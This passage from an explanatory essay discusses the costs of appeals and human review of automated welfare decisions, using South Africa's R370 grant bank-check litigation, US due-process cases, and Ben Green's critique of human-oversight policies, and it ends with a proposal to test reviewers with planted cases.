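Appeals correct mistakes and let people be heard, and they cost little because few people appeal. If 5% of the hardship office's 30,000 refused claimants appealed, hearings at $400 each would cost $600,000, compared with $12 million if all of them appealed. But some of those who didn't appeal would have good cases.

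American courts have weighed the cost of hearings explicitly. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare payments, because a person wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting for one. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It weighed how much the person stood to lose, how far an earlier hearing would reduce the risk of error, and what that hearing would cost the government. This is close to breakeven analysis, and the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw soon objected that it left out dignity. Hardship claimants are about as desperate as the people in *Goldberg*, but that ruling protects people already receiving benefits, and most hardship claimants are applying for the first time.

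Opt-outs protect people's choice of how an institution treats them. Rules that California's privacy regulator adopted in 2025 let consumers opt out of automated decisions on matters such as loans, housing and jobs, and businesses must comply from January 2027. A business generally need not offer the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. This exception spares businesses from running two complete systems, and applicants from guessing whether asking for a human will make them look weak.

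### South Africa's bank checks

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 (about $23) a month to adults under 60 with almost nothing to live on. It began in May 2020 as pandemic relief. The High Court judgment on the grant, *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), describes how the vetting worked. From April 2022 people could apply only online. Software looked for each applicant in government records, including tax, unemployment insurance and student aid records. It also checked with the banks how much money had entered the applicant's account that month. If the total was above the income limit, which has been R624 since August 2022, the system refused the grant. When the two checks disagreed, the bank check prevailed. Applicants could appeal only online and could not submit new evidence.

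Suppose a woman borrows R400 from a neighbour, and her sister sends her R300 to buy medicine for their mother. She has earned nothing, but she is refused because the bank check finds R700. The system could also exclude people who shared an account with a relative, or whose names remained in a government database after they had lost a job or finished a course. Many others never reached the check because they had no smartphone or internet connection. The government suggested that people in rural areas could borrow a phone, perhaps from their chief.

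It is unclear how many eligible people the vetting excluded. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 estimate that 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million people, were wrongly rejected because of outdated records. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the decline in recipients to the new digital process. But the government also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 that April, so the software can't have caused the whole drop.

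Judge Leonard Twala accepted that the state needs safeguards against fraud when it pays millions of people, and he upheld the questions on the form about how applicants supported themselves. He objected to the bank check partly because it measured the wrong thing. He held that "income" means regular money from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means regular money a person has a legal right to receive. Neither the neighbour's loan nor the money for medicine would count. Both sides accepted that the government databases were unreliable, and Twala found it incomprehensible that officials kept using them.

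He also concluded that the government was using the checks to limit the number of recipients and save money. The government estimated that more than 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify, but budgeted for only 10.5 million. He ruled that both checks were unconstitutional and that the fully automated bank check violated the rights to equality and social security. He ordered the government to accept applications in person, allow new evidence on appeal, and plan increases in the grant and the income limit, but he let it set the amounts.

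This judgment doesn't settle whether efficiency can justify sacrificing a human value, because much of the saving wasn't an efficiency gain. A hospital doesn't become more efficient by turning away patients it has a duty to treat. If the state could afford only 10.5 million grants, it could have openly lowered the income limit and let voters judge the decision. The organisations' lawyer, Jason Brickhill, made a similar argument on appeal.

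The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. allAfrica's *South Africa* reported that the Treasury warned the changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. But that estimate is for raising the grant and the income limit, and is little guide to the cost of vetting people more carefully. The welfare agency's lawyer made a better argument for automation, saying that the system held about 15 million people and that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". This is plausible, since spending ten minutes a month on each person would take more than 15,000 full-time staff. Brickhill replied that only the minority of new applicants who couldn't apply online would need to apply in person.

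That answers the objection to in-person applications, but not the worry about losing the checks. allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful* reports that the Treasury warned in its grounds of appeal that the risk of fraud would be high without them. As a compromise, the software could ask an applicant to explain a deposit before refusing her, and send only the doubtful explanations to an official.

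The appeal judges had not ruled by 25 November, when Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the government was postponing its plans for a permanent benefit until they did. The High Court's order is suspended in the meantime, according to the Daily Maverick (2026), so the automated checks continue nearly two years after a judge declared them unconstitutional.

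### Whether human oversight is a real remedy

Most of these laws rely on a human to catch the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and argued that they have two flaws. The first is that people oversee software badly, deferring to it when it is wrong and often overruling it when it is right. The second is that requiring oversight makes faulty software look acceptable. An agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human overseer, who then takes the blame for a system she didn't choose.

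In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, when sentencing, provided that the scores came with written warnings and didn't determine the sentence. At a South African court hearing, the welfare agency's lawyer admitted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal. The regulations he was defending didn't let them submit new evidence on appeal.

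Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit its case to public review. This would have helped in South Africa, where the agency itself described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its reports.

A defender of oversight can reply that Green's first point is too general. Most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm did worse than it would have, but the hotline staff in Allegheny County often noticed when a score was wrong. What reviewers know and which cases they see may explain the difference. Courts can also reject token reviews. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber dismissed drivers whom its software had flagged for fraud. Accuracy isn't the only purpose of oversight, since a refused claimant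 may also want somebody to answer to her.

This reply works only if the reviewer can do something useful. European data-protection authorities say she must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. She also needs information the software lacks, which at the hardship office usually means talking to the claimant. She needs enough time, and her managers mustn't treat her disagreement with the software as a problem to investigate, as Nevada planned to do with its unemployment referees.

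Time is the easiest of these to cut. Suppose staff time at the hardship office costs $80 an hour, so the $400 for a hearing pays for five hours, including gathering evidence and writing a decision. Hearings for all 30,000 proposed refusals would cost $12 million. If a caseworker instead spent five minutes reading each one, the office would pay $200,000, less than 2% as much. It could still tell the public that a human reviews every refusal, even though the cases would not really be reviewed.

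A law could make this harder by requiring the office to test its reviewers. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-ray display. The office could plant 200 wrong refusals and 200 correct ones among the real cases, then count how many of each the reviewers reversed. Reviewers who reversed 150 of the wrong refusals and 10 of the correct ones would be doing valuable work. If they reversed 10 of each, the office would have to change how they worked or stop calling it oversight. The overall rate at which reviewers overrule the software can't show whether their review is effective, because a rate of 2% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the files.
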